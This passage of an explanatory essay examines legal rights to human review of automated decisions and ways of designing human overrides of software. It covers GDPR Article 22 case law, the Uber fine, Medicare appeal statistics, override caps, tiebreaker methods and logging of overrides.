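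Some decisions have too many goals for any of these tests to apply. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 19,545 applications to a selective American university. Admissions officers saw a score from one of two equally accurate models, chosen at random. The models disagreed on which tenth of the ranking more than 70% of applicants belonged in, but showing officers the higher score hardly changed an applicant's chance of admission.

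The officers may have been using good judgement or ignoring useful advice. The experiment can't show which, because the university wants a varied class as well as strong students, and there is no single correct list of whom to admit. The experiment could still test whether different officers reach the same decision on similar applications, as the Texas researchers did with magistrates.

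## Legal rights to a human decision and to a review

Some laws give people a right to a human decision even if the human would do no better than software. The best known is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which has applied since May 2018.

### What Article 22 prohibits

The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), has set out when Article 22 applies. Under the CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023), three conditions must all hold:

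1. Somebody or something has made a decision about a person.
2. The decision rests solely on automated processing.
3. It has legal effects for the person, or affects them in a similarly significant way.

The regulation's own example is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. Such a decision is unlawful, even if the person never complains, unless it is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent.

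An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. When a law authorises the decision, Article 22 leaves the safeguards to that law, but the court held that they must include the same rights. A tax office can therefore decide millions of returns by computer if a statute allows it. A person reviews the decision only if the taxpayer asks, and usually after it has taken effect, so the remedy is a review rather than an override.

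Many disputes are about the meaning of the word "solely". The housing caseworker who could only press the button for the decision letter does not make the decision a human one. The manager who has the power to change results but signs every one without reading it probably doesn't either. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in favour of drivers whom Uber had removed for alleged fraud, because Uber's staff had played little more than a symbolic part. The Dutch data-protection regulator took a similar position in draft guidance in 2025. According to the trade news site PPC Land, the draft requires human assessors to have real authority to overrule the software and to use that authority when a case calls for it.

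### When a score is itself the decision

A lender refused a loan to a woman in Germany after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a credit agency. SCHUFA scores people by grouping them with others who have similar characteristics and looking at whether those others repaid. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that it only sent information to lenders, who made the decisions themselves.

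The CJEU rejected that argument in December 2023. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low. The CJEU held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it, so Article 22 applies to the agency. On SCHUFA's reading, the woman could not have obtained an explanation from anyone. The agency would have owed her none because it had made no decision, and the bank generally would not know how the agency had calculated the score.

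The ruling depends on how lenders use a score in practice. Even if a bank gives its loan officers full power to ignore a score, the score may still count as the decision if they almost never use that power. The judgment sets no percentage threshold and gives no test for distinguishing officers who read each file and agree with the score from those who never read the file. A bank would be wise to record what else its officers considered.

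Credit scores remain legal in Europe if an exception covers them. German law has a provision on scoring, but the German court doubted that it qualified as an exception, because it regulates how lenders use scores, not how agencies produce them. The CJEU left the German court to decide whether it qualified.

### What an explanation has to contain

People can hardly contest a decision if they don't know what went into it. In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract, relying on an automated credit assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The refusal was hard to understand because she had a good credit score, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). An Austrian court found that the firm had not given her meaningful information about the logic it used. The court enforcing this finding did not know what the firm had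 to disclose, so it asked the CJEU.

The CJEU answered in February 2025. According to its summary, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the firm must describe the procedure it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. It may be appropriate to tell her how much different data would have changed the result. For example, the firm might say that she would have passed if she had lived at her address for two years instead of eight months. She could then see whether the firm had her address history wrong. Sending her the algorithm would not be enough, since few people could work out from a formula what had counted against them.

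Companies can still protect trade secrets, but they can no longer decide alone what is secret. They must show the disputed material to a regulator or court, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's. National law cannot set a general rule exempting trade secrets from disclosure. In November 2025 a German administrative court ordered SCHUFA to explain how it had calculated individual scores, PPC Land reports.

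### The €825 million fine on Uber

In 2020 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human-rights group, complained to the CNIL, France's data-protection regulator, on behalf of more than 170 Uber drivers. Part of the complaint was that Uber's software had cut the drivers off from the platform. The CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) explains that the regulator passed the case to its Dutch counterpart because Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam.

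The Dutch regulator investigated events from 2018 to 2022. Uber's software tracked how drivers behaved and how passengers rated them, and acted in two situations:

- **Suspected fraud:** the software suspended drivers temporarily, for instance when it concluded that they had taken needless detours to raise the fare or had accepted trips they did not mean to complete.
- **Low ratings:** the software suspended drivers temporarily, and removed them permanently if their ratings stayed low.

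The regulator found that no person took part in these decisions. Drivers lost their income from Uber while their accounts were closed, so the effect on them was significant and Article 22 prohibited the decisions. The regulator also found that Uber had breached Article 13 by not telling drivers enough about the automated decisions. It fined Uber €824,990,000 on 17 August 2026 and announced the fine four days later. Only one GDPR fine has been larger, the €1.2 billion that Ireland imposed on Meta in 2023.

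Uber disputes both the facts and the amount. It says that fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it never automated permanent removals (Sterling, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). But according to Gore-Langton's *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights* (2026), Uber said that it no longer removes drivers permanently by automated means alone, which would imply that it once did. Uber told the Associated Press that the regulator had examined "historic policies that were discontinued years ago" (ABC News, *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts*, 2026). It says that its current policies include human review and a chance to appeal.

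Even if Uber is right about permanent removals, it could still have broken the law, because a temporary suspension also stops a driver's income. The length of a suspension matters more than the fact that it is temporary. Losing two weeks of work is surely significant enough for Article 22 to apply, but losing an hour may not be.

On the size of the fine, Uber points out that it removed only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That would make the fine about €6.5 million per driver, but this calculation leaves out other years and all the drivers whom the software suspended on suspicion of fraud. The regulator has not published the total number of drivers affected. It based the fine on Uber's worldwide turnover, which was about €44.5 billion in 2025. The legal maximum is 4% of turnover, or about €1.78 billion, so the fine is a little under half the maximum.

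The regulator did not have to show that any suspension was mistaken. Some of the drivers may well have taken needless detours, and a person who checked their trips might have suspended them too. The drivers receive none of the fine, but PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped them obtain their data, is preparing a class action for compensation.

Uber has appealed. It has stopped the violations, and no court has given a final ruling, according to *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, a summary published on 8 October 2026 by the EDPB, the board of European data-protection regulators.

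### Other laws, and when they apply

A change the European Commission proposed in November 2025 might have helped Uber. It would turn Article 22 into a list of conditions for automated decisions and let a company decide by software alone even where a person could have decided instead. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, objects that this would remove the prohibition. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reports that a draft from the member states' negotiations left Article 22 unchanged, which suggests that they had doubts too. According to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, they agreed their position on the whole package on 21 October 2026 and then had to negotiate with the European Parliament. The existing text applies until those talks produce a new law.

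Article 14 of the EU's AI Act instead governs how companies design "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that assess people for credit or public benefits. The person overseeing such a system must be able to stop it, decide not to use it in a particular case, and disregard, override or reverse its output. The design must also help that person understand the system's limits and stay alert to automation bias. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign this oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it.

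A screen with no way to enter a different result would be hard to reconcile with Article 14 of the AI Act. But the Act does not treat software as AI if it only carries out rules that people wrote, so it would not cover a calculation like universal credit's. Article 22 of the GDPR covers both AI and rule-based software. Article 14 also does not give the person affected a right to have anyone use the override.

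Article 14 does not apply yet. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026) explains that most rules for high-risk systems were due to start applying in August 2026, and that the EU separated its AI Act amendments from the rest of the package so that it could postpone those rules in time. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* reports that member states' representatives confirmed a deal with Parliament on 13 May 2026. The new dates are listed below, along with three other laws.

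| Law | Main requirement | Status in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI Act, Article 14 | People overseeing high-risk AI can override it | Applies from 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products |
| EU platform work directive | A person decides whether to suspend or close a worker's account | EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to pass national laws |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | People can obtain human intervention after a significant automated decision | New rules in force since 5 February 2026 |
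| California's SB 1120 | A doctor or other qualified professional decides whether care is medically necessary | In force since 1 January 2025 |

Uber's drivers would have gained most from the platform work directive. It requires a person to make any decision to close an account, and a platform cannot avoid this through its contract or a driver's consent. The platform must give drivers written reasons and reply to any request for a review within two weeks. The directive also protects staff from dismissal or discipline for overriding the software. NaviHealth's employees, who reportedly risked their jobs by departing from the projected number of days, had no such protection.

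Britain, by contrast, loosened its rules. Companies there used to need one of the three exceptions to make a significant decision by software alone. Now they may generally do so if they tell people about the decision and let them comment, contest it and obtain human intervention. Tighter limits remain for decisions based on sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. A decision counts as automated if it had no "meaningful human involvement", so having someone sign it without reading the file should not exempt it from these rules.

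California's law bars state-regulated health insurers from letting software refuse, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. The professional who decides must consider the patient's own medical history, which a doctor cannot do when signing 50 denials in ten seconds.

### Ben Green's objection

All these laws rely on people to catch software's mistakes. Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argues that people usually can't. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he examined 41 policies that call for human oversight. Some ban decisions made without any human involvement, some require that an official keep the final say, and others require the involvement to be meaningful. He then compared the policies with research on how people use algorithms, which found people following bad advice, rejecting good advice and letting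 their biases influence which advice they reject.

Green also claims that such policies do harm. If an agency wants to use an inaccurate or unfair tool, it can answer critics by pointing out that an official makes the final decision. The agency then uses the tool without fixing its faults, and the official takes the blame when something goes wrong. Article 22 can encourage this, because a company can escape the prohibition by adding a person. If Uber had hired clerks in 2019 to confirm each suspension after a quick look at the screen, drivers might have lost the same income and had a weaker legal case.

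Green proposes requiring agencies to justify their use of an algorithm before they adopt it, and to show with evidence that the people overseeing it can do what the agency expects of them. The public or its representatives would then have to approve the plan. An agency could not defend a tool by promising human oversight if the evidence showed that people could not correct its errors.

The field studies support Green only in part. The judge in Dane County and the call screeners in Allegheny County seem to have caught some bad advice, which counts against the broad claim that people cannot do so. But these results are also a reason to accept Green's demand for evidence from each workplace, since nobody could have guessed them from the wording of the rules.

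Another reply is that catching errors is only one reason to involve a person. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price list nine roles for people in automated systems, including giving reasons, treating the person affected with dignity and slowing a process down. A benefits officer who misses most of the software's errors may still be good at listening. But the three scholars also criticise lawmakers for adding a human without specifying the role. The role matters because someone trained to listen may be useless for checking calculations.

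In Australia's Robodebt scheme, a rule that a person must investigate each debt would have limited the damage by slowing the process down, even if that person had poor judgement. Green could answer that averaging people's incomes was unlawful however slowly it was done, and that such a rule might have prolonged the scheme by making it look careful. But Green's approval process would take years to set up, and until then a driver wrongly suspended by software still needs to be able to tell a person that the road was closed.

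### Review after the decision

Reviewers have an easier job than the people Green describes. They see far fewer cases, and the person complaining often tells them where to look for a mistake. Contested decisions are also probably wrong more often than decisions in general, so reviewers have fewer correct decisions to overturn by mistake.

All of this depends on people complaining. Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide health cover to older and disabled Americans for the federal government, shows how seldom they do. The insurers often require prior authorisation, meaning that they must approve a treatment before the patient has it. The health research organisation KFF compiled the figures for 2024:

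| Prior authorisation in 2024 | Number | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Requests decided | 52.8 million | |
| Refused in full or in part | 4.1 million | 7.7% of requests |
| Appealed | about 470,000 | 11.5% of refusals |
| Reversed in full or in part | about 380,000 | 80.7% of appeals |

These figures cover refusals by people as well as by software. The four-in-five reversal rate applies only to refusals that were appealed, and the 380,000 reversals are about 9% of all refusals. The share of all refusals that were wrong could be anywhere from about 9%, if every refusal that was not appealed was right, to about 98%, if every one of those was wrong. This range assumes that every reversal corrected a mistake, but some may only reflect new evidence, as in Australia's aged-care reviews.

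For a report published in 2022, federal inspectors measured errors more directly by having experts check a random sample of 250 prior-authorisation refusals that 15 large Medicare Advantage insurers had issued in one week of June 2019. Of the refused requests, 13% met Medicare's coverage rules. If the same share held in 2024, about 530,000 refusals that year were wrong. Even if every successful appeal corrected one of these mistakes, at least 150,000 would have remained in place. The sample is old and small, so these estimates are rough, but 13% is a much better guide to the error rate than 81%.

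The US Supreme Court met the same difficulty in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), when it considered whether the government could stop a man's disability benefits before giving him a hearing. Officials had reversed 58.6% or 3.3% of decisions, depending on which decisions one counted. The court held that bare statistics rarely show whether a procedure is fair, and let the government stop the payments before a hearing. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), it had required a hearing before officials could end welfare payments, because people on welfare may have nothing else to live on while they wait.

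Under the *Mathews* approach, the person affected bears the consequences of a mistake until someone corrects it. A Medicare Advantage patient may wait up to 30 days for an answer to an ordinary appeal, or 72 hours if the case is urgent. The patient's doctor has to write letters and find records, usually without pay. A patient whose insurer stops paying for a nursing home can ask for a fast independent review, but has to pay for the extra days if the reviewer agrees with the insurer.

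The insurer risks much less. Suppose it wrongly refuses 100 scans that cost $2,000 each, and 12 patients appeal and win. It pays for those 12 scans, which it owed anyway, and keeps $176,000 that it should have spent on the other 88 patients. Unless a regulator intervenes, the insurer has little financial reason to look for its own mistakes.

Under Medicare's rules, an insurer that rejects an appeal over a refused treatment must send the case to an independent reviewer, even if the patient does not ask. But the patient or the doctor still has to file the first appeal, and in 2024 almost nine in ten refusals were not appealed.

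## Ways of arranging overrides

Because so few people appeal, many wrong decisions stand unless someone corrects them before they take effect. An organisation doesn't have to let staff override everything or nothing. Five limited arrangements are possible, shown here for the caseworker who knows that a tenant's son has moved out:

| Arrangement | What the caseworker could do | Main problem it addresses |
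| --- | --- | --- |
| One direction only | Remove a deduction, but not add one | Overrides that take help away from someone who needs it |
| Closed list of grounds | Remove the deduction if a lease proves it wrong | Overrides based on a hunch |
| Second person's approval | Propose a change that a colleague must accept | One person's mistakes or favours |
| Limited number | Change up to five awards a month | Overriding as a habit |
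| Earned authority | Change awards if most of their past changes proved right | Differences in skill |

### Overrides that can only help the applicant

One-way overrides, like those in the Australian Senate's aged care bill, suit decisions in which a wrongful refusal does much more harm than a wrongful grant.

Canada's immigration department, IRCC, gives applicants similar protection by limiting the software instead of the staff. According to IRCC's *Question Period Note* (2026), its tools can approve the eligibility part of a routine application but cannot refuse an application or recommend refusal. Officers assess the rest, so they never have to overturn an automated refusal. For most visas and permits, an officer also makes the final decision. The Government of Canada's *Uses of technology across the department* lists two exceptions, including the electronic travel authorisation, in which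 software gives some final approvals.

The published evidence is mainly about speed. IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022) reports that officers can assess the eligibility of simple files 87% faster with the system. This figure doesn't show whether applicants receive fewer wrongful refusals.

An officer might also take the lack of an automatic approval as a bad sign. The department trains officers not to, but the applicant may still wait longer than others. In *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* (2023), which covers two work-permit tools, IRCC reasons that tools that only approve people cause no negative impacts themselves. Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Is This Not Enough?*, compared the department's assessment of its visitor-visa tool with applicants' discussions on Reddit and concluded that such assessments do not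 adequately capture the effects of waiting. Reddit users may not be typical applicants, but a late approval can still harm someone, for example if the visa arrives after a sister's wedding.

One-way overrides also leave overly generous decisions in place. When the budget is fixed, other applicants pay for those.

### Listed grounds and second opinions

A closed list of grounds for an override works best when someone else can check each ground, as with a lease. Pilots' exceptions to the TCAS rule are a short list of this kind.

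Hospitals have had trouble with looser arrangements. Many keep medicines in automated cabinets, which normally open only after a pharmacist has checked the order. In an emergency, a nurse can override the cabinet and take the medicine at once. *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use*, a review of research on these cabinets, describes frequent overrides in cases that were not urgent, and confusion about which overrides hospitals allowed. One untested proposal in the review is to open the cabinet only for specific clinical reasons.

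A list can fail by leaving out a ground that someone needs, such as carers' health for the man whose wife is about to have surgery. It can also fail by including a ground that covers almost anything. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* examined more than four million dismissed alerts at two Saudi hospitals, where staff could choose from 11 reasons. For 43.3% of the alerts they chose "physician approved override", which identifies who made the decision but not why. An office could keep its list short, though incomplete, by allowing unlisted grounds only with a second person's approval.

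Requiring approval for overrides is common in finance. *Input and Output Overrides*, a rule from the Central Bank of the United Arab Emirates (CBUAE), requires institutions to document and justify each override of a model and have someone with enough authority approve it. They must also limit how often staff override models and by how much.

There is little direct evidence that requiring approval for overrides improves decisions. In Allegheny County, child abuse screeners still rejected faulty scores when they needed a supervisor's agreement, but researchers could not show how many bad overrides the requirement prevented. A supervisor who hears only the caseworker's argument is likely to agree. Reading the file first gives the supervisor a better chance of noticing a mistake, but it takes longer, and an approval that arrives after the decision letter has gone out is too late to override the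 decision.

### A fixed number of overrides

A cap on overrides forces staff to choose which disagreements matter most. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) models this choice for caseworkers who find housing for homeless people. By default, each available place goes to the neediest household, but the caseworker can override the default to help a household that would benefit more.

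The caseworker has *k* overrides left and *τ* periods in which to use them, including the current one. If *V* is the total benefit the caseworker can expect, the best policy is to override when:

gain now ≥ *V*(*τ* − 1, *k*) − *V*(*τ* − 1, *k* − 1)

The right side is what the override would be worth if the caseworker saved it. Suppose a caseworker has one override and two weeks left. Each week, an override has a 50% chance of gaining nothing, a 25% chance of gaining 2 units of benefit, and a 25% chance of gaining 10. A saved override is worth 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 10 = 3 units on average, so in the first week the caseworker should use it for a gain of 10 but not for a gain of 2. With three weeks left, the threshold for using it rises from 3 to 4.75 units, because the caseworker would have two later chances of a large gain instead of one.

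If the possible gains were 5 and 7 instead of 2 and 10, the saved override would still be worth 3 units, but both gains would exceed that, so the caseworker should use the override at the first opportunity. Pokharel and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of distributions, multiplying every gain by the same amount does not change how often the caseworker should override. That frequency depends instead on the shape of the distribution. In their examples, caseworkers should save overrides when a few cases offer very large gains, and use them early when most gains are similar.

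The researchers also studied placements in St. Louis between 2008 and 2014. Caseworkers there chose between emergency shelters and transitional housing, which is scarcer and offers more support. They used their own judgement, so the researchers trained a simple decision tree to infer the caseworkers' usual rule and counted departures from it as overrides.

The odds that a caseworker would send a household to a shelter against the inferred rule were 19% lower when 4.4 more households than usual had left transitional housing in the previous week. The odds of any override were 24% higher on Mondays than from Tuesday to Friday. Caseworkers may have used their discretion early in the week, or the more difficult weekend cases may have waited until Monday. The city had no cap on overrides, so the data do not show whether a cap would work. They also do not show whether the overrides helped anyone.

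The model also assumes that caseworkers know how much each override would gain. If they can't tell good overrides from bad ones, a limit won't improve their choices, though it will reduce the harm. Unused overrides lose their value at the end of the month, so staff may use them on weak cases. And if the software's error rate suddenly rises, staff will run out of overrides when they need more. An office can reduce this risk by letting staff ask for extra overrides and treating a rush of requests as a warning about the software.

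### Authority for people with a good record

Some people override much better than others, as some of the bail judges did, so an agency could give the power to override only to those whose past overrides have mostly been right. This would also make Raz's idea of separate authority for each person more practical, because the agency would rely on results instead of staff members' opinions of their own experience.

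The main difficulty is telling skill from luck. If only 45% of an assessor's overrides are right in the long run, there is still about a 13% chance that at least 12 of the first 20 will be right, which would make the assessor look at least 60% accurate. Over 200 overrides, the chance of looking that accurate is practically zero, but many assessors would take years to make that many.

New staff have no record, so they could write down what they would have decided, without changing the automated decision, until the agency has enough cases to judge them. The agency should also compare people on similar cases, or an assessor who handles mostly simple files will look better than a more skilled colleague who handles difficult ones. If only some staff can override, a tenant's award may depend on who opens the file. The agency can avoid this by sending every disputed case to someone who can override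 the decision.

### Deciding separately, with a tiebreaker

All five arrangements let a person see the software's answer before deciding whether to change it. In another arrangement, the person and the software can decide separately. If they agree, their decision stands; otherwise, a second person who hasn't seen the software's answer decides the case.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) tested this method on ten existing datasets of decisions by 1,229 people on 3,220 cases, with subjects including skin cancer, bowel lesions, fake videos and rearrests. The researchers simulated the tiebreaker by pairing people's unaided answers by computer, then compared its accuracy with that of people who had received the AI's advice. The tiebreaker was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points and by 4.45 points overall.

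The two methods differ in what happens when the first person and the AI disagree, which was in about a third of cases. The researchers' averages work out as follows for every 100 cases:

| | Cases | Right in the end, with advice | Right in the end, with a tiebreaker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI right, first person wrong | 21 | 7.1 (34%) | 14.9 (71%) |
| AI wrong, first person right | 13 | 10.4 (80%) | 6.1 (47%) |
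| Total | 34 | 17.5 | 21.0 |

These rounded averages give a gain of 3.5 points, a little below the researchers' direct estimate. People who received advice mostly kept their first answer, whether it was right or wrong. The second person had no earlier answer to defend, so they agreed with the AI much more often when it was right. The tiebreaker did worse when the AI was wrong, but the AI was right in 77% of cases.

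In 16 comparisons with people who received explanations of the AI's answers, the tiebreaker did better in 11, about as well in two, and worse in three. Those three came from a test of fake hotel reviews in which unaided people were right only 51% of the time, so the second person was little better than chance.

The tiebreaker can still be less accurate than the software alone. If each person is right with probability *p*, the AI is right with probability *a*, and their errors are independent, the method's accuracy is:

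*pa* + *p*²(1 − *a*) + *p*(1 − *p*)*a*

If the people are right 70% of the time and the AI 80%, this arrangement is right 82.6% of the time, which is better than either alone. If the AI is right 90% of the time, the result is 86.8%, so the AI would do better alone. The tiebreaker beats the AI only when *a* is below *p*² / (*p*² + (1 − *p*)²), or about 84% in this example. The AI systems in the ten datasets were right between 52% and 87% of the time. Many current systems are more accurate, so for the tiebreaker to help, the people would also have to be more accurate or have information that the software lacks.

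The method also takes more staff time. Berger and colleagues found that 22% to 49% of cases needed a second person. If each judgement takes six minutes, 1,000 cases require 100 hours for the first judgements and another 22 to 49 hours for the tiebreaks. All of those hours are extra for an organisation that would otherwise let the software decide alone.

The most skilled people are most useful as tiebreakers, because they then see only the disputed cases. When a highly accurate person broke the tie, results on the least accurate people's cases were 17 points better than when those people received AI advice. When another of the least accurate people broke the tie, results were slightly worse than with advice. Because the first person has to judge every case unaided, the method should also help staff keep the skills that Bainbridge feared they would lose.

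### Finding out whether overrides help

An organisation that allows overrides should record each one, with the software's answer, the person's answer and the reason. Canadian federal agencies must complete a questionnaire about their automated systems. An agency gets two points if people can override the system and one if it logs the overrides, regardless of whether the overrides are right. Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) answered yes to both questions for its work-permit tools.

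A log can also be full of useless entries. At the two Saudi hospitals, staff gave no reason for 37.7% of the alerts they dismissed. Of the 13,461 reasons they typed themselves, 68% were meaningless, such as "CCCC". Staff are more likely to write useful reasons if they have time and somebody reads what they write.

Even a complete log of overrides can mislead. Suppose software grants or refuses 10,000 applications and staff override 500 of its decisions. Every override has a written reason, and applicants win appeals against only ten, so the manager reports that 98% of the overrides were sound. Two experienced assessors then decide the 500 cases again, without seeing what the software or the staff decided. They also decide a random 475 of the other 9,500 cases and find 19 errors, which suggests about 380 errors among the 9,500.

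| | Staff overrode the decision | Staff left it alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Software was wrong | 220 | 380 |
| Software was right | 280 | 9,120 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 |

The overrides corrected 220 decisions and spoiled 280, so the office would have made 60 fewer mistakes without them. The office could not see this from appeals, which uncover few wrongful refusals and almost no wrongful grants. The second column also shows that staff caught only 220 of 600 errors, or 37%. The office could not have learned from the log alone how many they missed.

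The repeat decisions must be blind, or the assessors may agree with what they see. IRCC does something similar when its officers fully review a share of the applications that its visa software would approve. If the officers know why they have received a file, the review is a weaker test.

Checking only a small sample also gives people more time for each decision. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave workshop participants 20 minutes to check an AI's grades for 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating.

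A lender can track whether loans that officers approve against the software's advice are repaid, but it can't learn whether the applicants they turn away against that advice would have repaid. FICO's *Model Management Best Practices*, a guide from a company that sells credit scores, suggests approving a small portion of these applicants anyway and tracking their payments. A lender can afford a few bad loans, but police could not test their own judgement this way because it would mean leaving women without protection.

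Later results can also be hard to interpret. *Risk Assessment Overrides*, a study of 259,571 people on federal supervision in the United States, found that officers' changes to risk levels did not improve prediction. But if an officer raises a man's risk level and closer supervision then keeps him out of trouble, the change will look like a mistake.

An office can also measure the hit rate by inserting known errors. If it adds 100 files with wrong decisions to the normal workload and staff catch 40, their hit rate is about 40%, give or take ten points. It can measure the false-alarm rate the same way, using files with decisions known to be right. The inserted errors should resemble real ones, since a misplaced decimal point is easier to notice than an outdated household record. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends using known errors to train staff as well, and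 making sure that overriding doesn't hurt their careers.

### When the rule itself is wrong

A caseworker can correct one award after seeing the lease, but if the software misreads every lease date, all the other awards stay wrong. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates correcting individual results from "systemic oversight", in which someone watches results over time and can recalibrate, redesign or retrain the system.

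A cluster of overrides can show an agency where to look for a problem. Suppose assessors normally override 2% of home-care decisions but override 45 of the 300 about people with cerebral palsy, where 2% would be six. If one assessor made 40 of those changes, the agency should look at that assessor's work first. If 25 assessors in eight offices made them, the formula is a more likely cause, but the agency should still have some of the cases decided blind, because assessors in many offices can share the same mistaken belief.

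Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, looked for such clusters at the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group. Of about 1,500 different alerts that interrupted staff, 11 accounted for nearly half of all overrides. One of them warned that a patient was not under the right isolation precautions for an infection. Overrides of this alert rose sharply in April 2023, mostly at one site, around the time the hospitals stopped requiring everyone to wear masks.

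Technicians found no error in the alert's logic. Interviews showed that its designers had meant it for infection-control administrators, but a later change had made it interrupt bedside nurses, who did not think the task was theirs. The nurses could dismiss the alert thousands of times and it would still go to the wrong people. The researchers recommended sending it silently to the administrators instead.

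People may override a model often even when it is good. The CBUAE rule requires banks to recalibrate or replace any model that staff override often and by a lot. A similar rule for bail could have led courts to recalibrate or replace an algorithm that ranked defendants better than most of the judges who overrode it. FICO suggests first asking whether staff understand the score, whether they know something it leaves out, and whether it has become less accurate.

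Some faults, like the date error in Australia's Penalty Zone, produce no cluster of overrides because nobody handling a single case can see them. So an agency also has to test the software directly, for instance by applying the law by hand to a sample of cases and comparing the results.

Once an agency suspects that a rule is wrong, somebody needs the power to suspend it for everyone. Trading firms have stop controls for this, but a benefits agency can't switch everything off, because people need their payments. It can instead suspend just the harmful step, as the head of Australia's employment department did in July 2024 by pausing the cancellation of payments. The agency should decide beforehand who can do this and what evidence is enough, so that a warning from junior staff doesn't wait two years for an answer, as one did during Robodebt. It also has to find and correct the earlier cases,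 since suspending a rule helps only people whose cases haven't been decided yet.
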